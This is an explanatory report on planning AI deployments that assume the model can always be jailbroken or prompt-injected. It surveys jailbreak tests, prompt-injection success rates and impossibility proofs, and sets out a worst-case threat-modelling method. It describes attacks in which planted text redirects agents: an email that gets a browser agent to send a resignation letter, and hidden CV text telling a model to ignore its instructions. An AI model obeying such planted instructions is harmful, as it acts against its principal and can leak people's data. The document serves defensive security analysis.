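# Deciding which applications are acceptable for AI models that can always be jailbroken

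## What does it mean to plan for a model that can always be jailbroken?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then trains it further to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse certain requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and companies use them to answer customers, sort job applications, write software and read email. Nobody has managed to stop people from wording text in ways that get a model to do what its developer, or the company using it, did not want. The result may be a dangerous answer in a chat window, or a theft if the system can send email or move money. Anyone who deploys a model therefore has to decide which tasks, data and powers it may have despite this weakness.

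### The model and the system around it

A prompt is the text a model receives, and it usually has several authors. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the model in an application, writes standing instructions, such as that the model is an airline's support assistant and should discuss nothing else. The user types a question, and ordinary software may then add a web page, an email or a file. Untrusted input is any text that someone the deployer does not trust could have written or altered.

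The model's output is also text. To let the model act, a deployer connects it to tools, which are programs that run when the model writes a request in a set format. The model might send a message through a mail tool, for example, or delete a document through a file tool. Each permission to read particular data or take a particular action is called a privilege, and a model that acts through tools is called an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by six security agencies, warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models at their core.

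Deployers use both probabilistic and deterministic safeguards. Probabilistic safeguards, such as safety training and classifiers meant to detect attacks, work some of the time. A deterministic safeguard is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, if the mail tool accepts only addresses inside the company, no prompt can make it send a message elsewhere unless the tool has a bug.

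### The user and the outsider

A user jailbreaks a language model by giving it an input that gets it to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The term comes from phones, which owners jailbreak to remove the manufacturer's restrictions, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024).

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its principal, the person it is supposed to work for. Often an outsider has planted the text in a page, email or file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the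 agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI also gives a hypothetical in which the planted email asks for tax documents. Sending them would be exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it.

Writers use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" loosely. Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. But an early post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described prompt injection as something a user does, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025)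 deliberately uses "prompt injection" whoever the attacker is.

When deciding what a model may do, it matters more who the attacker is than what the technique is called. A user who attacks chooses every word, sees the answers and can try again. He wants something that the developer or deployer is withholding, such as instructions for a weapon or, in an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a large discount from a car dealer's chatbot. An outsider may never use the system directly. He writes a web page or an email that the model later reads, and he gains the use of someone else's privileges. For example, an outsider who tricks an assistant into opening a user's mailbox gains access that the user already had.

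So the two attackers threaten different applications. If an assistant reads one employee's mail, that employee poses little risk, and most of the risk comes from the people who can write to her. A public chatbot with no tools reads only what its user types, so the user is the main risk. The distinction is sometimes less clear, for instance when an honest user copies an outsider's hostile text from a website into the prompt.

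### Why the weakness is hard to remove

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC publication by David C, a technical director there, describes a system for recruiters. The system gives a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

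Web developers know a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command: find the customer whose name is "...". A visitor who types a quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest of his text as part of the command, which could make it print every customer's record. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database then handles that text as a value, whatever characters it contains. Hardware can give operating systems comparable protection by marking areas of memory as holding data that the processor must not execute. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares AI agents to operating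 systems and finds no equally firm boundary between commands and data for language models.

This is because a model doesn't separate instructions from data. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and computes the next token from all of them.

Developers put tags around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the deployer, the user or a tool, and train the model to give some tags more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how those tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could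 learn only the effects of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all tags removed, the figure was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in the tag for user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

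Writing style leaves the same trace inside the model as the role tag, and when the two conflict, style has the stronger effect. Attackers can choose their style even though the developer controls the tags. Confusion about roles also seems to affect behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe found the least confusion and 70% when it found the most.

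Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. They ask that a model's control decisions (whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) stay the same when an outsider re-encodes the same content, say by adding a meaningless string to it. They prove that no model which processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations can guarantee this. One step concerns telling the sources apart. If a representation is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible guesser errs with probability

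½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce overlapping representations and 0 if they produce identical distributions of them. Any overlap leaves some error.

The result is narrower than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the model's deeper layers instead of deriving it. They also require exact equality, so a model would fail if its chance of refusing moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. They rule out only a guarantee, and a model without one could still resist nearly every attack. Their result also doesn't cover systems that enforce the separation by construction, for example with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with ordinary software outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow.

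Even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, it could still be misled by a false claim in the data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The paper considers two cases, one where the approval is real and one where an attacker made it up, and nothing the agent can see distinguishes them. The agent must then pay with the same probability in both cases, so lowering that probability to pay fewer forgers also means refusing more honest claimants.

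Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their proof does not show that such pairs of worlds always exist. A cryptographic signature or a question to the user would distinguish the two worlds in many pairs. Checks can therefore address this part of the problem, one kind of claim at a time. The problem is hardly unique to machines, since a clerk in an accounts department faces it too.

### The confused deputy

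David C proposes understanding prompt injection through an older idea from computer security, rather than as a relative of SQL injection. The idea comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, so that it could record statistics about its use. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

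The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and he tricked it into using that authority for him. A program that can be tricked this way is called a confused deputy. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler getting authority from both its owner and its user, with no way to keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his output file, but he can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one.

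That remedy works because a compiler is fixed code, so a programmer can attach the right authority to the part that writes statistics and to the part that writes debugging output. A model can't be divided this way, because any request it writes may depend on everything in its prompt. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He argues that deployers can make an attack less likely and limit the damage, but some risk will remain, and if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

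He says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes a little further. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and supports this with the record of defences that attackers have beaten. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, was still calling the problem unsolved in June 2026.

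### A different question

If that is right, we have no complete way to stop people from fooling the model, and we won't have one for a long time. But deployers can decide today what to let a model do, given that someone can fool it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues approached the problem this way in 2025. They gave up on reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents built on current models and asked which more limited agents could do useful work while resisting attack.

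OpenAI has come to much the same view. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Her employer expects customers to mislead her sometimes, so other systems cap how much she can give each one. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a person does, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. Such a model would still be far from immune. The six agencies told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. CISA (2026), the group's American member for civilian cyber security, announced this joint guidance on 1 May.

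The strict form of this attitude, which this report calls worst-case compliance, is to assume that the model will do whatever an attacker asks, within the powers it has. This is a planning assumption, not a prediction about any particular conversation. Most conversations contain no attack, and OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. How often attacks succeed against current models is an empirical question, and a deployer can believe the rate is low while still planning for an attack that works.

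The harm a jailbroken model can do depends largely on the powers it has. David C equates the potential impact of an injection with what could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. If the recruiter's model can only output a score, the hidden text in the CV wins an interview for a weak candidate, and a human interviewer will probably notice the weakness. If the model can also read the other applications and send email, hidden text with a different request could make it send strangers' CVs to the candidate, even though the model is no easier to fool. If a hostile user jailbreaks a chatbot with no tools, the worst case is the most harmful text the model can write.

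Planning this way can make an agent less useful. In the refund email example, a deployer who forbids the agent to act on anything in an email protects the company from forged approvals but also blocks real ones, so somebody has to handle those by hand or build a way to check them. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much a forged approval could cost, which is far more for a transfer of four million pounds than for a refund of forty.

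## Can every current model still be manipulated?

By the end of 2025, British government testers had jailbroken every model whose safeguards they had attacked. Since then, some tests of the best-defended models have failed to find a jailbreak, while other leading models were still jailbroken for less than $300. Successful prompt injection has also become rarer, but the success rate against a single model can range from zero to more than 75%, depending on the model's task and the number of attempts. This evidence supports the assumption behind worst-case compliance fairly well, although no one has shown that models can always be jailbroken.

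### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works for one request may fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to one model, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose experts pose as attackers, often in partnership with the companies that build the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing in which the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

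Jailbreaking had become harder, though. The institute's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. This is a big change from May 2024, when Cybersecurity Dive reported the institute's finding that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

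Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the institute tested them on one of the most heavily defended subjects. It found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of malicious request, partly because some companies run extra monitoring models that look for only one kind of request. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some companies' recent systems, while other companies' systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Resistance to jailbreaks improved least in models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and turn off any monitor, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

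The institute found that attackers sometimes don't need a jailbreak, because models answered some malicious requests directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, reports a test in which the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to write malware. It refused 89% of the time. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards that a product may have, so the refusal rate may be higher in use, but the test also didn't include attempts to trick the model.

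The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks, although OpenAI hopes that more intelligent models will be harder to fool. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands things that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Companies don't all defend their models equally well, so the comparison can't rule out that intelligence would help if they did.

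Later results also suggest that current models can still be manipulated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May the institute's team had also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The figure from the year before was seven hours, but it was for a different system and subject, so this doesn't show that progress on safeguards has stalled.

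The testers pass on what they find, and the companies try to fix it. This happened publicly with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak of the model prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic brought the model back around 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result against a known attack, but it is little evidence of whether the next one will be blocked.

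Some claimed jailbreaks are less serious than they seem. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, a model can discuss a forbidden subject without giving anyone dangerous help. The institute similarly cautions that its own figures measure whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answer.

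### The price of a jailbreak

The hours experts spend jailbreaking a model are hard to compare across models, because experts can get lucky and they learn as they go. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead ran the same attacks against four leading models. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together another 500.

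The team tried the combinations on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The team used the random search to estimate how much an attacker with the same tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.

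| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the price for Grok in the cyber area alone at $24. These figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with this particular toolkit, and are not market prices. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of an unguided search, so an attacker with a better method might pay less. Expertise helped against the weaker models. For Grok, about 6% of the random combinations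 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the combinations assembled by experts.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but the test behind them was limited. A technique that worked on 60% of the harmful requests in an area would not have counted. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adapts to the target, including the automated attack that the UK institute had announced in February, because such attacks are more complex and expensive. The leaderboard therefore measures how well models resist attacks that people can assemble from public parts, and FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard, not a certification that a model is secure.

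Robustness doesn't improve evenly from one version to the next. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

For society, the weakest model that people can access may matter most, since a terrorist can try another model if one refuses. A deployer is in a better position because they choose the model. For a public chatbot, choosing Fable 5 over Grok 4.5 would stop many casual attackers.

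### Prompt injection by setting

A model that resists jailbreaks may still follow instructions that an outsider has planted in the text it reads. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8. But when Anthropic tested the model in a browser without added safeguards, planted instructions succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios.

Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. In a competition with 28 scenarios, people tried to plant instructions that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user never intended. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Against Opus 5, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks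 that achieve their goal, was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen.

The other models did worse. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. They succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI's test had found no universal jailbreak, and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so its lead over competitors may be less reliable than the trend across its own models. However, it tested its own models without added safeguards, while the others may have had some.

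Anthropic's other tests use attackers who refine their attacks. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The models could reason at length before acting. The added safeguards inspect incoming text and, in the browser test, can also block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
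| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop control | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The same results look much better when measured per attempt. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without added safeguards succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The attacking program had been developed against earlier models, so nobody had tuned it to Opus 5 in particular.

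How often attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeed can depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A deployer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the model as a desktop assistant.

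Which settings are safer varies from model to model. In Anthropic's tests without added safeguards, attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.82% of attempts at desktop control and 29.7% in the browser. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had a rate of 2.25% on the desktop and 0.93% in the browser. Letting Opus 4.8 reason for longer lowered the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. An attack success rate therefore applies only to the model, safeguards and setting tested, and a deployer who changes any of these needs a new test.

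New model releases quickly make these figures outdated. The tests all date from July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Both are probably harder to attack than their predecessors, but Grok 4.5 is a reason not to assume so.

### What zero successes can show

The zero in the browser test is the most reassuring number in the table. How much does it prove?

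Suppose that the 129 scenarios are independent trials and that the attacker has the same unknown chance p of success in each. The chance of seeing no success at all is then (1 − p)^129. This shrinks as p grows, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

If the true rate were above 2.3%, a test of this size would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Lower rates are hard to rule out. With a true rate of 1%, the test would still produce no successes about 27% of the time. When a test produces no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

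The number of scenarios is a safer basis for the bound than the number of attempts. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, 1,290 in all, and using that total would lower the bound to about 0.23%. But attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, because if the first attack on a scenario fails, the second is more likely to fail too. The desktop figures for Opus 4.6 show this. If attempts had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success each, at least one success within 200 would have been practically certain, but the observed rate was 78.6%.

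FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations, out of roughly 100 million possible ones. By the same calculation, if those 1,000 were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks.

All of these bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers don't pick their attacks at random from a tester's collection. If exactly one of a thousand possible attacks on an agent works, a tester who tries 129 of them at random will miss it 87% of the time and report a perfect score. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually find it and then use nothing else, so the success rate in deployment may jump from zero to nearly 100%.

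Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows less about how it will hold up against an attacker who adapts. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

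Anthropic adds that its own adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know their target's system, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. This argument seems fair for an outsider attacking one company's custom-built mail assistant. It is less convincing for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on his own copy until an attack works and then send that attack to a stranger.

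### The impossibility arguments

Testing cannot establish that a model will always be open to manipulation, or that it never will be, so some theorists have tried to settle the question with proofs. Pant and colleagues' argument about instructions and data is one such attempt, and three others are relevant to jailbreaks.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, from 2023, Wolf and colleagues argue that if a model has any chance at all of behaving in some way, then some prompt will bring that behaviour out. They describe the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly, with a small weight α, and one that behaves well, with weight 1 − α. A prompt works like evidence about which component is writing. After it, the odds in favour of the bad one are

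α/(1 − α) × (probability of the prompt under the bad component) / (probability of the prompt under the good one).

An attacker can choose sentences that are more likely under the bad component. Suppose each sentence adds β to the logarithm of these odds. To leave the good component with a share of only ε, he needs about

n = [ln((1 − α)/α) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)] / β

sentences. Take β = 1 and ε = 1%. If the bad component starts at one in a million, 19 sentences are enough. If training makes it a thousand times rarer, one in a billion, the attacker needs 26. Training that makes bad behaviour rare in ordinary use may therefore give very little protection against someone who writes a longer prompt.

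Wolf and colleagues assume that a language model contains a coherent bad component, which stays distinguishable from the good one and keeps misbehaving after a long prompt. Their result may not apply to real models, because a model can give some tiny probability to almost any string of words without containing such a component. They also prove only that a suitable prompt exists. It might be longer than the model accepts, or so hard to find that nobody ever does, and the theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that checks the prompt first.

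Developers can filter a model's outputs as well as train it, but Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship*, also from 2023, that no such filter can be perfect. Part of their case rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some given behaviour. So no filter can always tell whether code written by a model does harm. Harm can also depend on facts outside the text that the filter can't access, such as what the user already knows.

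This argument rules out a filter that judges every case correctly. It doesn't rule out one that blocks whatever it can't understand, though such a filter would also refuse harmless requests from honest users. The argument also depends on the model helping the attacker get past the filter, so it doesn't show that a model that refuses, combined with a filter that is usually right, must fail.

The newest of the three, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025), is about filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Filters are normally built this way because one as large as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model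 has enough time to do a computation that reveals the actual request in the prompt, but the filter doesn't. They prove a similar result for filtering outputs in one natural setting.

The proof shows only that some such models exist, and it doesn't show that any commercial model is among them. It also doesn't rule out refusal by the model itself, which can interpret the harmful prompt, or monitors that read the model's internal activations, which aren't outside filters in the sense of the proof. FAR.AI recommends such monitors among other defences. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that good judgment has to be part of the model and can't be left to something simpler outside it.

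Together, the proofs make it unlikely that anyone will be able to offer a general guarantee against jailbreaks for a model that takes arbitrary text. But they don't measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. A deployer cares a great deal whether finding one costs $58 or would take a century of computing, and the proofs don't distinguish between the two.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* comes close to calling jailbreaks an ordinary engineering problem. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence, and companies with more vulnerable models could copy the others' defences. Progress on prompt injection has also been fast. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts in Anthropic's browser test fell from 31.5% to 3.7% without added safeguards. An attack copied from a forum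 will probably fail against the best models of late 2026.

But FAR.AI tested for known classes of attack, so it could hardly have found weaknesses to new ones, which tend to cause the trouble. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in mid-July, but a few weeks earlier a jailbreak of the same model had been serious enough for the US government to step in. Anthropic would presumably have reported excellent results against the attacks known in May, too.

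The record suggests that somebody will find a working attack during the years that a deployer keeps an application in use. Skilled testers broke every system they tried up to December 2025, then the newest ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, and then Fable 5. Nobody has shown that Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra has a universal jailbreak that a person could feasibly find, so saying "every current model" goes beyond the evidence. Still, it would be surprising if either model had none, and no existing test could rule one out.

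The improvements still matter because they reduce how many people can carry out an attack and how often attacks succeed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, choosing Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Luna cuts an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts from 43.9% to 2.0%. But any number of people can attack an assistant that reads mail from anyone on the internet, so even at 2.0% its owner should expect an attack to succeed eventually.

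## How should a deployer judge an application if the model may obey an attacker?

A deployer who expects an attack to eventually succeed needs to know what harm it would do. The following test assumes the model does whatever the attacker asks, so the deployer can work out the worst case before estimating how often attacks succeed.

1. List everyone who can put text in front of the model.
2. List every action the system can take and every kind of output that can leave it.
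3. Assume that an attacker controls the model and picks the most harmful combination of those actions and outputs.
4. Subtract what the attacker could do just as easily without the model.
5. Ask whether the remaining harm has a limit, whether anyone could reverse it, whether anyone would notice it, and who would bear it.
6. Accept the application, shrink it and repeat the test, or refuse it.

Take an invented example. An online shop wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, writes replies and pays refunds.

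People other than customers can also put text in front of the assistant. Anyone who knows its address can write to it. When it opens an order, it also reads the delivery note that a buyer typed at the checkout, perhaps months ago. If it can open a courier's tracking page, whoever controls that page can also feed it text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it similarly warned that every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry an attack on a browser agent.

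The assistant's three actions are looking up an order, sending an email and paying a refund. An attacker can have the assistant look up every customer's order and email him their names, addresses and purchases, even though each action seems harmless alone. He can also claim one refund after another. It doesn't matter at this stage how strange this behaviour would look or whether the model has ever done anything like it.

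Subtracting the harm an attacker could do just as easily without the model keeps the deployer from blaming the model for old problems. If the shop's clerks already refund any customer who reports a broken parcel, a dishonest customer gains little by fooling the assistant instead. That no longer holds if the lie used to take half an hour on the phone and a script can now repeat it a thousand times a night. The attacker had no way to get strangers' addresses before, so the deployer subtracts nothing from that harm.

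The refunds and the addresses also differ at the fifth step. The shop can limit daily refunds, it will see them in its accounts, and any money lost is its own. Nobody can take back a leaked address. The leak may go unnoticed for months, and it harms customers who had no say.

So the shop should reject this version and reduce what the assistant can do. Ordinary software could let the assistant see only the orders of the verified customer it is answering, and could limit both the size of each refund and the daily total. The worst an attacker could then do is take a known amount of the shop's money. Some applications can't be restricted this way because they need the dangerous combination to serve their purpose. In those cases, the deployer has to either accept the worst case or not deploy the application.

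### What a lower success rate buys, and what a cap buys

Once the worst case is tolerable, it makes sense to ask what attacks will cost on average:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.2% chance of working. The 0.2% is the best single-attempt rate in the July 2026 Gray Swan benchmark, and the other numbers are invented. On average, two attacks would succeed each year. Together they would cost the shop up to $100 if a cap limits each to $50, but up to $500,000 if the assistant also pays suppliers and each attack can move $250,000.

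| Success rate | Each success moves $250,000 | A cap limits each success to $50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | $500,000 | $100 |
| 0.02% | $50,000 | $10 |

The cap cuts the loss 5,000-fold, from $500,000 to $100. Making the model ten times harder to fool would be a great achievement for its developer, but it would cut the loss only tenfold. To match the cap through robustness alone, the attack success rate would have to fall to one in 2.5 million. When no attack succeeds in testing, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at three divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate that low would therefore take about 7.5 million independent scenarios without a successful attack, while the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark of September 2026 has 37 scenarios.

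The deployer also knows the cap much better than the success rate. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.4%, twice July's figure, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate rose much more in a coding test in the same document. After Gray Swan trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 went from 2.7% to 91% on the same 40 scenarios. (Both figures exclude added safeguards and include requests that a filter passed to the older Opus 4.8.) Anthropic considers the new attacker unrealistically strong, but a deployer who had put 2.7% into the formula would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of 34. Even at 91%, a thousand attacks on the capped assistant would cost only $45,500.

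The three terms also depend on each other. An assistant that can pay out $250,000 will attract more attackers, and more skilful ones, than one that can pay out $50. A cap on payouts therefore probably lowers the number of attacks and their success rate as well.

But the cap has to cover everything an attacker can do with one successful jailbreak. If it limits each refund but not the total, an assistant that refunds $50 every ten seconds from Friday evening to Sunday evening pays out $864,000.

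Caps also cost money. Suppose 2,000 honest customers a year are owed more than $50, and each takes $5 of a clerk's time. The cap then costs $10,000 a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents $500,000 in losses. But a shop that could lose at most $80 per successful attack would waste money on the cap, because it would save only $60.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An average of two successes a year doesn't tell the shop how likely it is to get through a year with none. Since k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success is

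1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.2% and k = 1,000, this is about 86%. A tenfold lower rate brings it down to 18%.

The desktop results for Opus 4.6 showed that real attempts aren't independent, and other published rates show how far off the formula is. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July rates for one and fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for up to a hundred attempts on that older model, from another Gray Swan test.

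| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time. Rounding doesn't explain this for Opus 5, since the formula would predict 2.2% even if the true rate were 0.15%.

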